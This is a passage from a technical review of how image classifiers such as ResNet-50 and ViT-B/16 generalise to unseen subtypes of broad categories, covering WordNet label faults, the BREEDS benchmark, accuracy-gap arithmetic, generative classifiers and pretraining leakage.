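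None of this work measures how often a picture in ImageNet-22K has the wrong *broad* label, which is the number that matters most here. It is still possible to work out how bad the labels would have to be to explain the result. Suppose ResNet-50 were really just as good on unseen subtypes as on seen ones, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the unseen test pictures had wrong broad labels, over and above the error rate in the seen set. If the network lost the point on every one of them, then

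$$91.0\,(1 - \varepsilon) = 60.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \approx 0.33.$$

For wrong labels to explain the whole 30.3-point gap, a third of the unseen pictures would need to be in the wrong broad category. That is more than five times the estimated 6% label error rate for ImageNet-1K, which includes mix-ups between close relatives that would leave the broad category correct. An extra 6% of wrong broad labels would lower accuracy from 91.0% to about 85.5%, which accounts for 5.5 points of the gap. Wrong labels could therefore make the gap look noticeably larger than it is, but they are very unlikely to be the main cause.

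Someone could replace this estimate with a measurement by checking the 7,500 unseen test pictures by hand. This would not take an expert, since recognizing a fish is much easier than naming its species.

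## How WordNet decides what counts as an unseen subtype

The ImageNet-22K test uses WordNet for two decisions. A synset belongs to "bird" if it sits anywhere below "bird" in WordNet, and it counts as a separate subtype if it has its own WordNet ID. Neither rule requires looking at the photographs. But WordNet's links are based on word meanings, and similarity in meaning doesn't always match similarity in appearance, so a correctly labeled picture can still be put in the wrong group.

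### Where meaning and appearance come apart

Santurkar and colleagues ran into this problem when they built BREEDS, and they describe three faults that make WordNet a poor source of visual categories.

Some of WordNet's groupings are abstract. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", but they don't look alike. The BREEDS paper lists groupings that other researchers had made by running a clustering program on WordNet, including a "covering" group that contained window shades, running shoes, football helmets, book jackets and pyjamas. Nothing about how pyjamas look would lead a network trained on book jackets to give them the same label.

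WordNet also covers some categories in much more detail than others. The part below "dog" is 25 times the size of the part below "cat", so the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy is a poor measure of how specific a category is. The clustered groups included "organism", which contains the whole animal kingdom, and "produce". An unseen subtype of "organism" could be almost any living thing, a much wider range than for "produce", where it might be another kind of squash.

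Some synsets have several parents, which breaks the rule that each subtype has exactly one broad category. The clustered groups "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, including bow ties, jerseys and diapers. If the official answer for a bow tie is "covering", a classifier that answers "commodity" is marked wrong even though WordNet places bow ties under both.

These faults affect the 25 categories of the ImageNet-22K test to different degrees. Because people picked the categories by hand, none is as vague as "covering", although "appliance", "utensil" and "geological formation" each cover quite varied things. The uneven detail remains, with the IN-25 networks training on 117 kinds of dog but only five of cat. Any synset with double parents among the 25 categories would have two right answers, but the test would accept only one.

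### Unseen in name only

The more serious problem for this test is separating seen classes from unseen ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K both have classes at several levels of WordNet. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, but the extra synsets in ImageNet-22K follow no such rule and can sit directly above or below an ImageNet-1K class. Others have no WordNet link to an ImageNet-1K class but show the same thing, or something that looks just like it.

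The table gives examples from within the 25 categories.

| Class in ImageNet-1K (seen) | Synset outside ImageNet-1K (unseen) | Broad category | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | tiger cub | big cat | child |
| stingray | roughtail stingray | fish | child |
| quail | bobwhite quail | bird | child |
| house finch, goldfinch | finch | bird | parent |
| indigo bunting | bunting | bird | parent |
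| hen | hen, under a different ID | bird | duplicate |
| German shepherd | police dog | dog | same animals, no link |
| several cat breeds | alley cat | cat | same animals, no link |
| violin | viola | musical instrument | look-alike |
| monarch butterfly | viceroy butterfly | insect | look-alike |

The tiger cub, roughtail stingray, finch and bunting all appear in the *imagenet synset to human label map*, a public list of ImageNet's synsets. ConceptNet's *en tiger (n, animal)* page, which links to WordNet, lists "tiger cub" as a type of tiger and "tiger" as a type of big cat. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the quail, police dog and alley cat. The second hen and the viceroy come from *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil and colleagues, 2023), and the viola comes from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023).

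Some of these pairs give away the answer more than others. The second "hen" is the same bird again. Tiger cubs give away less, because cubs look different from adults and the training photographs of tigers may include few of them. Some pictures filed under "finch" probably show house finches and others show species that ImageNet-1K lacks. The two groups could be hard to separate, because *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) found that ImageNet-21K's images are not consistently labelled at the same level of the hierarchy. Two photographs of the same species could therefore have labels of different breadth.

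The viceroy is the most debatable case. It is a separate species that resembles the monarch so closely that every network Galil and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures "monarch". That is an error when the task is to name the species, but a hold-out test counts it as correct because both species become "insect". The viceroy is still a valid unseen subtype because the network has never trained on one, though it is a very easy one.

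### What it takes to remove the overlap

Software can find ancestors and descendants by following WordNet's links, but it would miss police dogs and alley cats because neither synset is an ancestor or descendant of the breeds in its pictures.

Yang and colleagues wanted pictures from ImageNet-21K that show nothing from ImageNet-1K's classes, for use in out-of-distribution detection. They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors and descendants. They then removed every class below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and lacks some of the links between them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to "cattle". They also removed classes that could fall under a broader reading of an ImageNet-1K class.

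The researchers still had to check the remaining classes by eye. For example, nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet-1K class. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing the pictures, and ended up with 637 classes and 31,807 images.

A hold-out test does not need all of this, because it needs to keep the unseen kinds of known categories that Yang and colleagues had to exclude. But their experience with living things is a bad sign for the ImageNet-22K test, because more than half of its categories are animals and fungus, which come from the part of WordNet they considered too unreliable to use.

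### Which way the overlap pushes the result

Overlap makes the gap look smaller, and the size of the distortion is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the unseen test pictures really show seen subtypes, and the network does as well on those as on other pictures of seen subtypes. If $a^*$ is its accuracy on the genuinely unseen pictures, then

$$a_U = f\,a_S + (1-f)\,a^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_S - a^* = \frac{a_S - a_U}{1-f}.$$

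ResNet-50's gap of 30.3 points on IN-25 would become 33.7 points if 10% of the pictures counted as unseen actually showed subtypes seen in training, and 37.9 points if 20% did. No published audit measures this share, $f$, for the 25 categories. The 20% to 53% that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in other collections cannot be used instead, because it includes background objects and covers all 1,000 classes. Wrong labels make the gap look larger, so the two problems may partly cancel out.

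Su and colleagues list two seen subtypes of bear and nine of insect in IN-25, but BREEDS, which draws only on ImageNet-1K, uses four bears and at least 17 insects. IN-25's seen subtypes therefore leave out some classes that the stated rule would include, and Su and colleagues don't explain why. If they dropped those classes, the networks just had fewer subtypes to learn from. If some of the classes ended up among the unseen subtypes, that would matter for the pretrained ResNet-50, which had already trained on them, but not for networks trained from scratch.

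Some categories were hard despite the overlap. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch recognised 96.0% of the pictures of seen big cats but only 5.3% of the unseen ones, barely above the 4% expected from guessing. This is surprising because the unseen big cats may include tiger cubs. The low score may be partly because WordNet's big cats are an odd collection. ConceptNet's *en big cat (n)* page lists ligers and tiglons, which are crosses between lions and tigers, alongside the saber-toothed tiger, which is extinct and has never been photographed alive.

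### How BREEDS repairs the hierarchy

Santurkar and colleagues avoided much of this by using only ImageNet-1K classes. None of those classes contains another, so no unseen subtype can be the parent or child of a seen one. They then edited the hierarchy above the classes by hand. They deleted some nodes, removed others while joining their parents to their children, inserted placeholders above nodes to push them further down, and linked nodes to new parents.

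1. **Regroup by appearance.** The researchers remove nodes such as "covering" that convey nothing visual, and attach their children elsewhere. In the finished tasks, an umbrella is an "accessory" and a tile roof is a "man-made structure".
2. **Equalise depth.** They move nodes up or down until categories of similar breadth are the same number of steps from the top. "Dog" ends up level with "cat" and "flower", however many breeds WordNet lists.
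3. **Keep one parent per node.** The edited hierarchy is a tree, so no class can fall into two broad categories at the same level. They drop some ImageNet classes that fit nowhere.
4. **Sample equal numbers of subtypes.** A program takes the nodes at a chosen depth as the broad categories and draws the same number of subtypes at random from each. It skips categories that have too few.
5. **Split at random.** Half of each category's subtypes become seen and the other half unseen.

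Human judgement enters only in the first three steps. Once the hierarchy exists, anyone can generate a new task by choosing a different depth or starting point. Santurkar and colleagues generated four:

| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Depth | Broad categories | Subtypes per category (seen + unseen) | Example categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 13 | 10 + 10 | mammal, furniture |
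| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 30 | 4 + 4 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 17 | 2 + 2 | ape, bear |
| Nonliving-26 | non-living things | 5 | 26 | 2 + 2 | fence, ball |

In Living-17, a network learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is tested on polar bears and brown bears. It learns "ape" from gibbons and orangutans and is tested on gorillas and chimpanzees. In Entity-13, the unseen subtypes differ more from the seen ones. The seen mammals include tigers, hippopotamuses and Siamese cats, and the unseen ones include llamas and armadillos.

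However, broad categories are not necessarily harder overall. Santurkar and colleagues point out that narrower tasks have more similar subtypes, but also differ from broader ones in the number of categories and the number of training pictures per category. Accuracies on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

### Oddities that survive the repair

Some near-duplicates remain, because ImageNet-1K has them too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a handful of ImageNet-1K class pairs that are essentially the same. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that annotation errors in ImageNet-1K carry over into test sets derived from it. In Entity-13, corn is a seen kind of produce and "ear", meaning an ear of corn, is an unseen one. In Nonliving-26, laptops are a seen kind of digital computer and notebooks are an unseen one.

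Some WordNet categories still group objects by function. A network learns "timepiece" from digital watches and stopwatches, then has to apply the label to a parking meter. It learns "ball" from volleyballs and punching bags.

As on CIFAR-100, a few odd classes cannot change overall accuracy much, because each of the 52 unseen subtypes in Nonliving-26 accounts for only 1.9 points.

The random split also introduces some luck. There are six ways to divide four subtypes into two seen and two unseen, and the published tasks use one fixed split for each category. For "truck", fire engines and pickups are seen, while tractors and forklifts are unseen, which looks like a hard split. Hard and easy splits should largely even out across 17 or 26 categories, but measuring the remaining effect of luck would require repeating the random split.

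### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on the tasks, from AlexNet to the much deeper DenseNet-121. Accuracy usually fell by more than 30% on unseen subtypes, but the networks that did best on seen subtypes typically kept a larger share of their accuracy.

Su and colleagues repeated the test on Living-17 and Nonliving-26 in 2026, using five networks, two of them newer designs. The table gives gaps in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

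| Network | Living-17 seen | Living-17 unseen | Gap | Nonliving-26 seen | Nonliving-26 unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.8 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 84.1 | 46.5 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 80.9 | 42.9 | 38.0 |

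The gaps run from 29 to 37 points on living things and from 33 to 39 on man-made objects. The "30%" in the 2020 paper could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. The new figures fit both readings, since nine of the ten gaps exceed 30 points and all ten networks lost between 32% and 52% of their accuracy. The agreement is reassuring because Santurkar and colleagues trained for 450 passes through the pictures on these two tasks, while Su and colleagues trained for 90.

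Four of the five networks had a larger gap on man-made objects. One possible reason is that people define many of these categories by use, as with the parking meter. Another is that Nonliving-26 has more possible wrong answers. The exception, ViT-B/16, scored only 63.2% on seen man-made objects, so it had less accuracy to lose.

If WordNet's faults caused the gap, a cleaned-up hierarchy should shrink it. Yet ResNet-50 lost 32.4 and 38.6 points on the BREEDS tasks, which use a cleaned-up hierarchy, compared with 30.3 on IN-25, which uses WordNet unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the BREEDS networks learned from two subtypes per category and the IN-25 networks from about 15 on average. Still, large gaps remained after researchers removed the worst groupings.

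Santurkar and colleagues found that their networks did about equally well on all categories when the subtypes were familiar, but unseen subtypes reduced performance much more in some categories than in others. They suggest that some categories are still broader than others, or that networks are more sensitive to new subtypes in some categories.

### People sorting the same pictures

When Santurkar and colleagues checked that people could make sense of their categories, they covered all four tasks and used workers they recruited online.

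Each worker saw two groups of 20 pictures, drawn from the seen subtypes of two broad categories. The groups had no names, so that workers would rely on the pictures rather than on what they knew about the categories. They sorted 12 new pictures of unseen subtypes into the two groups. A control version used new pictures of seen subtypes instead. The researchers paired every category with three others chosen at random, gave each sorting task to three workers and paid 15 cents per task. For Living-17, that comes to roughly 51 pairings, 612 pictures and 1,836 answers.

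On Entity-30 and Living-17, workers were slightly less accurate on unseen subtypes, but the difference was within the confidence interval, so there may have been no real drop. The accuracies are shown only in charts. The researchers also ran the experiment with the clustering program's groupings, and workers did consistently worse on those, even with familiar subtypes. This is good evidence that the hand-made repairs produced categories with a more recognisable common look.

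To compare a network with the workers, the researchers gave it the same kind of two-way choice and took the category to which it gave the higher probability as its answer. DenseNet-121, the most accurate of the six networks, beat the workers on seen subtypes but lost to them on unseen ones. Its larger drop was not caused by having more categories to choose from, since the workers also chose between two.

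The small human drop is harder to set against the 30-point gaps in the table, because a two-way choice hides most errors. When a network misclassifies a picture in Living-17, at least one of the 16 wrong categories has a higher probability than the right one. If only one does, the network will still win 15 of 16 two-way contests. With $K$ categories, an ordinary error rate $e$ therefore corresponds to a two-way error rate $e_2$ in the range

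$$\frac{e}{K-1} \;\le\; e_2 \;\le\; e.$$

ResNet-18 misclassified 38.6% of the unseen pictures in Living-17 and 9.9% of the seen ones. If it had to choose between only two categories, its error rates could be as low as 2.4% and 0.6%, which would shrink the gap from 29 points to less than two. People who show a small drop on a two-way test could likewise show a much larger one on the full 17-way task.

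Random pairing also makes most of the choices easy. Telling a wolf from a dog or a fox takes some care, but those are only two of the 16 categories it could be paired with. More often the alternative is something like a crab or a turtle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people agree with the boundaries between similar categories, where a questionable hierarchy would cause the most problems.

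Hiding the group names also did not remove what the workers already knew. Someone who sees 20 pictures of gibbons and orangutans will probably think "apes", and has almost certainly seen a gorilla before, while the network has not. The experiment works well as a check that the categories make sense, which was its purpose, but it does not measure how well people handle subtypes they have never seen. To measure that, the researchers would have needed pictures of subtypes obscure enough to be new to the workers too, such as rare beetles or deep-sea fish.

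## Whether more accurate pretrained classifiers have a smaller gap

Image classifiers have become much more accurate on standard tests since the first deep networks. Based on the error rates listed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, AlexNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet-1K validation images correctly, ResNet-18 69.8% and ResNet-50 76.1%. If the gap between seen and unseen subtypes shrank as accuracy rose, it might eventually close without anyone working on it.

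### The trend line of 2019

In a figure covering eight pretrained networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich examine whether more accurate classifiers have a smaller gap. They remark that the architectures proposed by then "hardly deviate from the trendline".

A network's pretraining accuracy predicts its score on unseen subtypes fairly well, even without information about its architecture. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, designers made networks far deeper and changed how the layers connect, but these changes apparently did not improve scores on unseen subtypes beyond what the gain in ordinary accuracy would predict.

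The remark is about how closely the points follow the line, though, and the gap depends on slopes. Let $p$ be pretraining accuracy, and suppose that seen and unseen accuracy both follow straight lines:

$$a_S = \alpha_S + \beta_S\,p, \qquad a_U = \alpha_U + \beta_U\,p.$$

The gap is then

$$a_S - a_U = (\alpha_S - \alpha_U) + (\beta_S - \beta_U)\,p,$$

which shrinks as $p$ rises only if $\beta_U$ is larger than $\beta_S$. All eight networks could lie exactly on their lines while the gap narrowed, stayed the same or widened. Hendrycks and Dietterich print neither the slopes nor the accuracies, so their remark doesn't settle which of these happened.

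All eight networks also had the same pretraining data, so the figure compares network designs and can't show the effect of a larger pretraining dataset. It predates vision transformers.

### More accurate networks keep a larger share on BREEDS

Santurkar and colleagues' networks had no pretraining, so they plotted accuracy on unseen subtypes against accuracy on seen ones. They also drew a line showing where networks would fall if each kept the same fraction of its accuracy on unseen subtypes as AlexNet did. The more accurate networks mostly fell above this line, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that gains on seen subtypes go together with better generalisation to new ones.

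The paper gives numerical accuracies for only three of the six networks, and those three are too similar to show a trend. On Entity-30, accuracy fell from 87.9% on seen subtypes to 50.0% on unseen ones for ResNet-18, from 88.8% to 51.7% for ResNet-34, and from 89.3% to 51.2% for ResNet-50. All three kept 57% or 58% of their accuracy, and the 95% confidence intervals for unseen subtypes are about ±1.3 points. The evidence for the trend comes from the charts, which cover a wider range of networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121.

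The effect in the 2026 rerun was in the same direction but small. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, relative accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.64 on Living-17 and from 0.53 to 0.54 on Nonliving-26.

### Five networks on IN-25

Su and colleagues report the most complete numbers for the 25 categories of the original test. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| Network | Seen accuracy (%) | Unseen accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative accuracy | Error ratio |
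|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 | 50.1 | 34.0 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 30.3 | 0.67 | 4.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 | 61.3 | 30.0 | 0.67 | 4.4 |

Whether ResNet-50 handles unseen subtypes better than AlexNet depends on the measure. ResNet-50 names the right category for 9.4 more of every hundred pictures of unseen subtypes, and it keeps 67% of its accuracy, compared with 64% for AlexNet. But its gap is 0.9 points wider, and its error ratio is 4.4, compared with 2.5 for AlexNet.

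The disagreement comes down to one number. Let $m$ be the points a network gains on unseen subtypes for every point it gains on seen ones:

$$m = \frac{\Delta a_U}{\Delta a_S}.$$

Start from a network with accuracies $a_S$ and $a_U$, and replace it with one that is more accurate on seen subtypes. Then

- relative accuracy rises if $m > a_U / a_S$;
- the gap shrinks if $m > 1$;
- the error ratio falls if $m > (1 - a_U)/(1 - a_S)$.

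The three thresholds are 0.64, 1 and 2.5 when AlexNet is the starting point. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, seen accuracy rose by 10.3 points and unseen accuracy by 9.4, so $m$ is 0.91, which is above the lowest threshold, just below the middle one and far below the highest. The thresholds come in this order whenever a network does worse on unseen subtypes, so relative accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to improve. The BREEDS trend concerns relative accuracy, so it can hold even if the gap never narrows.

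The threshold is hardest to meet for the error ratio because AlexNet made few errors on seen subtypes and many on unseen ones. ResNet-50 made 53% fewer errors than AlexNet on seen subtypes but only 19% fewer on unseen subtypes, even though its accuracy was higher by almost the same number of points on both.

ResNet-50 is the better choice of network because it classifies more pictures of unseen subtypes correctly. But the result gives little reason to expect ordinary progress to close the gap. If $m$ stayed at 0.91 as accuracy on seen subtypes rose to 100%, accuracy on unseen subtypes would reach about 69%. This is a rough estimate because it extrapolates from just two networks.

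ViT-B/16 doesn't fit the pattern. It beats AlexNet by 3.4 points on seen subtypes but is 1.2 points worse on unseen ones. A straight line from AlexNet to ResNet-50 predicts an unseen accuracy of 54.4% at ViT-B/16's seen accuracy, but ViT-B/16 scored 50.1%. ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T are both within half a point of the line. The random choice of test pictures gives each unseen accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it probably doesn't explain a shortfall of more than four points. Variation between training runs might explain at least part of it. Vision transformers also usually need more training data than convolutional networks, and half a million pictures may be too few.

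All five networks started from random weights, so these results can't show whether more accurate pretrained classifiers have a smaller gap. Each design's usual accuracy on ImageNet-1K can't substitute for pretraining accuracy, because those figures describe networks with different weights. They also don't carry over well to these tests, since ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are more than six points apart on ImageNet-1K but only one point apart on the seen subtypes of IN-25.

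### The same comparison on other tasks

The value of $m$ varies a lot between tasks. The table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50 on all four tasks where Su and colleagues trained both.

| Task | Gain on seen (points) | Gain on unseen (points) | $m$ | Relative accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 33.0 → 32.4 |
| IN-25 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 29.4 → 30.3 |
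| Nonliving-26 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 35.9 → 38.6 |
| iNat-25 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.89 → 0.83 | 7.4 → 12.6 |

The gap narrowed only on Living-17, by 0.6 points. That task has 1,700 test images in each group, which is too few to distinguish an $m$ of 1.25 from an $m$ of 1 when the gains are this small.

Even the BREEDS trend fails on iNat-25, the wildlife photographs. AlexNet has the smallest gap and the highest relative accuracy of the five networks there, although it is less accurate than the other three convolutional networks on both seen and unseen species. ConvNeXt-T is the most accurate on both, with 79.5% and 69.6%, but its relative accuracy is slightly lower than AlexNet's (0.88 against 0.89). Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the preserved fraction "typically" rises with accuracy, so this exception does not contradict their claim. To match AlexNet's relative accuracy,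 a more accurate network has to gain about 0.89 points on unseen species for every point it gains on seen ones.

### The one pretrained network

The only IN-25 result from a pretrained network is for Su and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50. Its gap was 28.0 points, compared with 30.3 for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

The two networks differ in more than pretraining, because the frozen one could adjust only its last layer to the broad categories. Su and colleagues tested the effect of freezing separately on the two BREEDS tasks, using the same two-stage training from scratch as on CIFAR-100. Across five network designs, freezing changed the gap by up to 2.7 points, sometimes increasing it and sometimes reducing it. For ResNet-50, the change was less than one point. So pretraining may well account for most of the 2.3-point difference on IN-25, but this is a guess because each network was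 run only once.

They report the gap but not the two accuracies behind it. A fall from 95% to 67% and a fall from 85% to 57% are both gaps of 28 points, but the error rate grows by a factor of 6.6 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. We would need both accuracies to know whether the pretrained network is better on unseen subtypes, and several pretrained networks to know whether there is a trend. The subtype lists, the code and many pretrained networks are public, so redrawing the 2019 figure with printed numbers should take fairly little work.

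### Networks above the line

A different way to ask the question is whether any network beats the trend. Effective robustness, the measure from Taori and colleagues, puts a number on this. In a hold-out test, with $\beta$ as the curve fitted to ordinary networks, a new network's effective robustness is

$$\rho = a_U - \beta(a_S),$$

the number of points by which it beats the prediction. Taking the line from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as $\beta$, ViT-B/16 has an effective robustness of about −4 points on IN-25. Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark about the trend line amounts to saying that $\rho$ was close to zero for all eight of their networks, with pretraining accuracy in place of $a_S$.

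In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) claim to have found networks above the line on two BREEDS tasks. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of a picture given a label, and uses Bayes' rule to find the label that best accounts for the picture. For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Their method works in four steps.

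1. Train the diffusion model on the seen subtypes, with the broad category of each picture as an extra input.
2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the test picture $x$, which gives a noisy picture $x_t$.
3. For each broad category $j$, have the model estimate the noise on the assumption that the picture belongs to $j$.
4. Repeat with many samples of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average error:

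$$\hat{j}(x) = \arg\min_j \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, j) - \epsilon\big\|^2.$$

(This assumes that the categories are equally common.)

Generative classifiers may handle unseen subtypes better because an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a few features separate the training classes. In Living-17, the seen bears are sloth bears and American black bears, which are both dark. If dark fur were enough to identify bears in training, an ordinary classifier might learn little else about them and then struggle to recognize a polar bear. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the bear's ears, muzzle and build. It may still give a polar bear image a low probability under "bear", but it will classify the image correctly if the probability is lower under every other class.

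Li and colleagues examined this reasoning in a toy problem with one reliable feature, one shortcut that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Logistic regression, a simple ordinary classifier, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, while linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, barely used it after 16. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test data.

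#### What they found on BREEDS

Li and colleagues report effective robustness on both Living-17 and Entity-30, with a much stronger effect on Entity-30. They show these results only in a plot, so the exact size of the effect isn't available. For scale, Santurkar and colleagues' ResNets scored 88% to 89% on the seen subtypes of Entity-30 and 50% to 52% on the unseen ones. A generative classifier with the same seen accuracy and, say, 56% on unseen subtypes would be about five points above the line. That would be real progress, but it would still leave a gap of more than 30 points between seen and unseen subtypes.

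The stronger effect on Entity-30 is a little surprising. Its categories include tools, dishes and accessories, whose members vary more in appearance than snakes or parrots do, and judging by the toy problem, generative classifiers should struggle when no feature is consistent. But Entity-30 has four seen subtypes per category, compared with two in Living-17, and the extra subtypes may help a generative model learn what the subtypes share.

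Effective robustness also doesn't guarantee a higher score. Two of Li and colleagues' main experiments used datasets where every group appears in training but some are rare. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the hardest group, compared with 32.9% for the best ordinary method. This gain involved no effective robustness, because overall accuracy rose too and the network stayed on the usual line. On CelebA, where the task is to spot blond hair and blond men are rare, the generative classifier did show effective robustness, but its score on the hardest group was only slightly above that of the best ordinary method, at 69.4% compared with 68.9%, and its overall accuracy was about three points lower.

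I would put some weight on the BREEDS result but not a great deal.

Li and colleagues took the results for ordinary networks from the 2020 BREEDS paper instead of training their own, and those results do not all fall on one line. On Entity-30, for example, a ResNet-18 trained on restyled pictures scored 71.0% on seen subtypes and 37.7% on unseen ones. Another ResNet-18, trained on noisy pictures, scored higher on seen subtypes (74.1%) but lower on unseen ones (35.8%).

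The diffusion model also has 395 million weights, compared with ResNet-50's 26 million. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets on three other image datasets and found little or no benefit.

The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. On datasets with two categories, the method used 100 noise samples per category. At that rate, classifying one picture into Entity-30's 30 categories would take 3,000 passes through the network, while a ResNet needs one. Li and colleagues themselves say these classifiers take an impractical amount of computation to run.

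Li and colleagues trained the diffusion model from scratch, but it works on compressed pictures, and the network that compresses them was pretrained on other images, which may have included held-out subtypes. To check whether this network mattered, they replaced it with a simple statistical compression on three other datasets. Accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group dropped from 79.4% to 61.7%, but on the other two datasets the classifier did better with the simple compression. Li and colleagues did not repeat the check on BREEDS.

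### When pretraining includes the held-out subtypes

This kind of exposure is the main difficulty for large pretrained networks. Many recent networks are accurate partly because they were pretrained on huge collections, and a bigger collection is more likely to contain the subtypes a test holds out. The table shows how this affects the two ImageNet-based tests.

| Pretraining data | Unseen subtypes of BREEDS | Unseen subtypes of IN-25 |
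|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | included, with labels | excluded, apart from overlapping synsets |
| ImageNet-21K | included, with labels | included, with labels |
| Web pictures with captions | almost certainly included | common ones very likely included, rare ones uncertain |

Pretraining can spoil BREEDS more easily, because its unseen subtypes are all ImageNet-1K classes. A standard pretrained ResNet-50 has already trained on about 1,300 labelled photographs of polar bears. If a new last layer learns "bear" from sloth bears and black bears and then labels a polar bear correctly, the result shows only that the network's features for polar bears resemble its features for other bears.

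Exposure without labels is milder than exposure with them. DINO-type networks learn from pictures alone, so they may have learned what polar bears look like without learning that people call them bears. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, falls between the two cases, since a caption may name the animal, only its broad category, or neither.

A network that had trained on the "unseen" subtypes would score higher on them than its seen accuracy predicts. On a plot like the one from 2019, this would look just like effective robustness, and readers could not tell from the plot whether the network had a better grasp of the category or had already seen the subtypes. Li and colleagues make the related argument that larger and more varied training sets help by bringing everything into the training distribution.

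#### Two studies with large pretrained networks

Two studies from 2025 use networks of this kind on related problems, but neither is a hold-out test. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS hierarchy with three networks: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and another that started from CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned both transformers on ImageNet-1K, so all three networks had trained on the classes in the test. The study examined changes in the mix of familiar classes, which required no unseen ones, so its results are not evidence about the seen-unseen gap of CLIP or ImageNet-21K networks.

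The other study, *BioCLIP 2* (2025), describes a network that starts from CLIP's weights and trains further on biological images. On a set of species classification tasks, including one devoted to rare species, it improved on the original CLIP by 30.1% on average. This result compares two networks on the same species, whereas measuring a seen-unseen gap requires comparing one network's accuracy on seen and unseen species. The tasks also require naming the species, which is harder than naming a broad category.

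A model may have seen a species in training even if the species is rare. Researchers can remove chosen species from their own training pictures, but if they start from CLIP's weights, they also have to consider whether those species were in the 400 million pictures CLIP was trained on.

#### How to check for exposure

Most of the check is simple for ImageNet-21K. A researcher can compare its WordNet IDs with those of the held-out subtypes, then look by hand for duplicates under other names, such as German shepherds labelled "police dog".

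Web pictures are much harder to check. Searching the captions for "polar bear" would miss photographs with captions like "our day at the zoo" and would turn up soft drink adverts and cartoons. Searching for similar-looking pictures would help, but it requires access to the pretraining collection and a rule for what counts as a match.

Su and colleagues trained from scratch on iNat-25 to prevent leakage from pretraining. This works, but it excludes the pretrained networks whose performance is in question. Another option is to remove the held-out subtypes from the pretraining data and then pretrain a large network. This gives an answer free of leakage but requires a full pretraining run.

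An easier option is to test on subtypes that are newer than the network, such as car models released after its pretraining data was collected. Su and colleagues mention newly catalogued species as a practical case where classifiers encounter new subtypes. These species would need checking before being used in such a test, because a species first described this year may have been photographed for decades, and those photographs could be in the pretraining data.

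## How the number and closeness of seen subtypes affect the gap

ResNet-50's gap on IN-25 averaged 30.3 points but varied greatly between categories. The network recognised 96.0% of pictures of unseen kinds of dog but only 5.3% of pictures of unseen kinds of big cat. Su and colleagues' results for each category suggest that this is partly because the training pictures covered 117 kinds of dog and only three kinds of big cat.

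The table shows 13 of the 25 categories. The gaps are calculated from the accuracies.

| Category | Seen subtypes | Seen accuracy (%) | Unseen accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 6.4 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 13.0 |
| Hoofed animal | 11 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 25.0 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 | 43.6 |
| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 10.3 |
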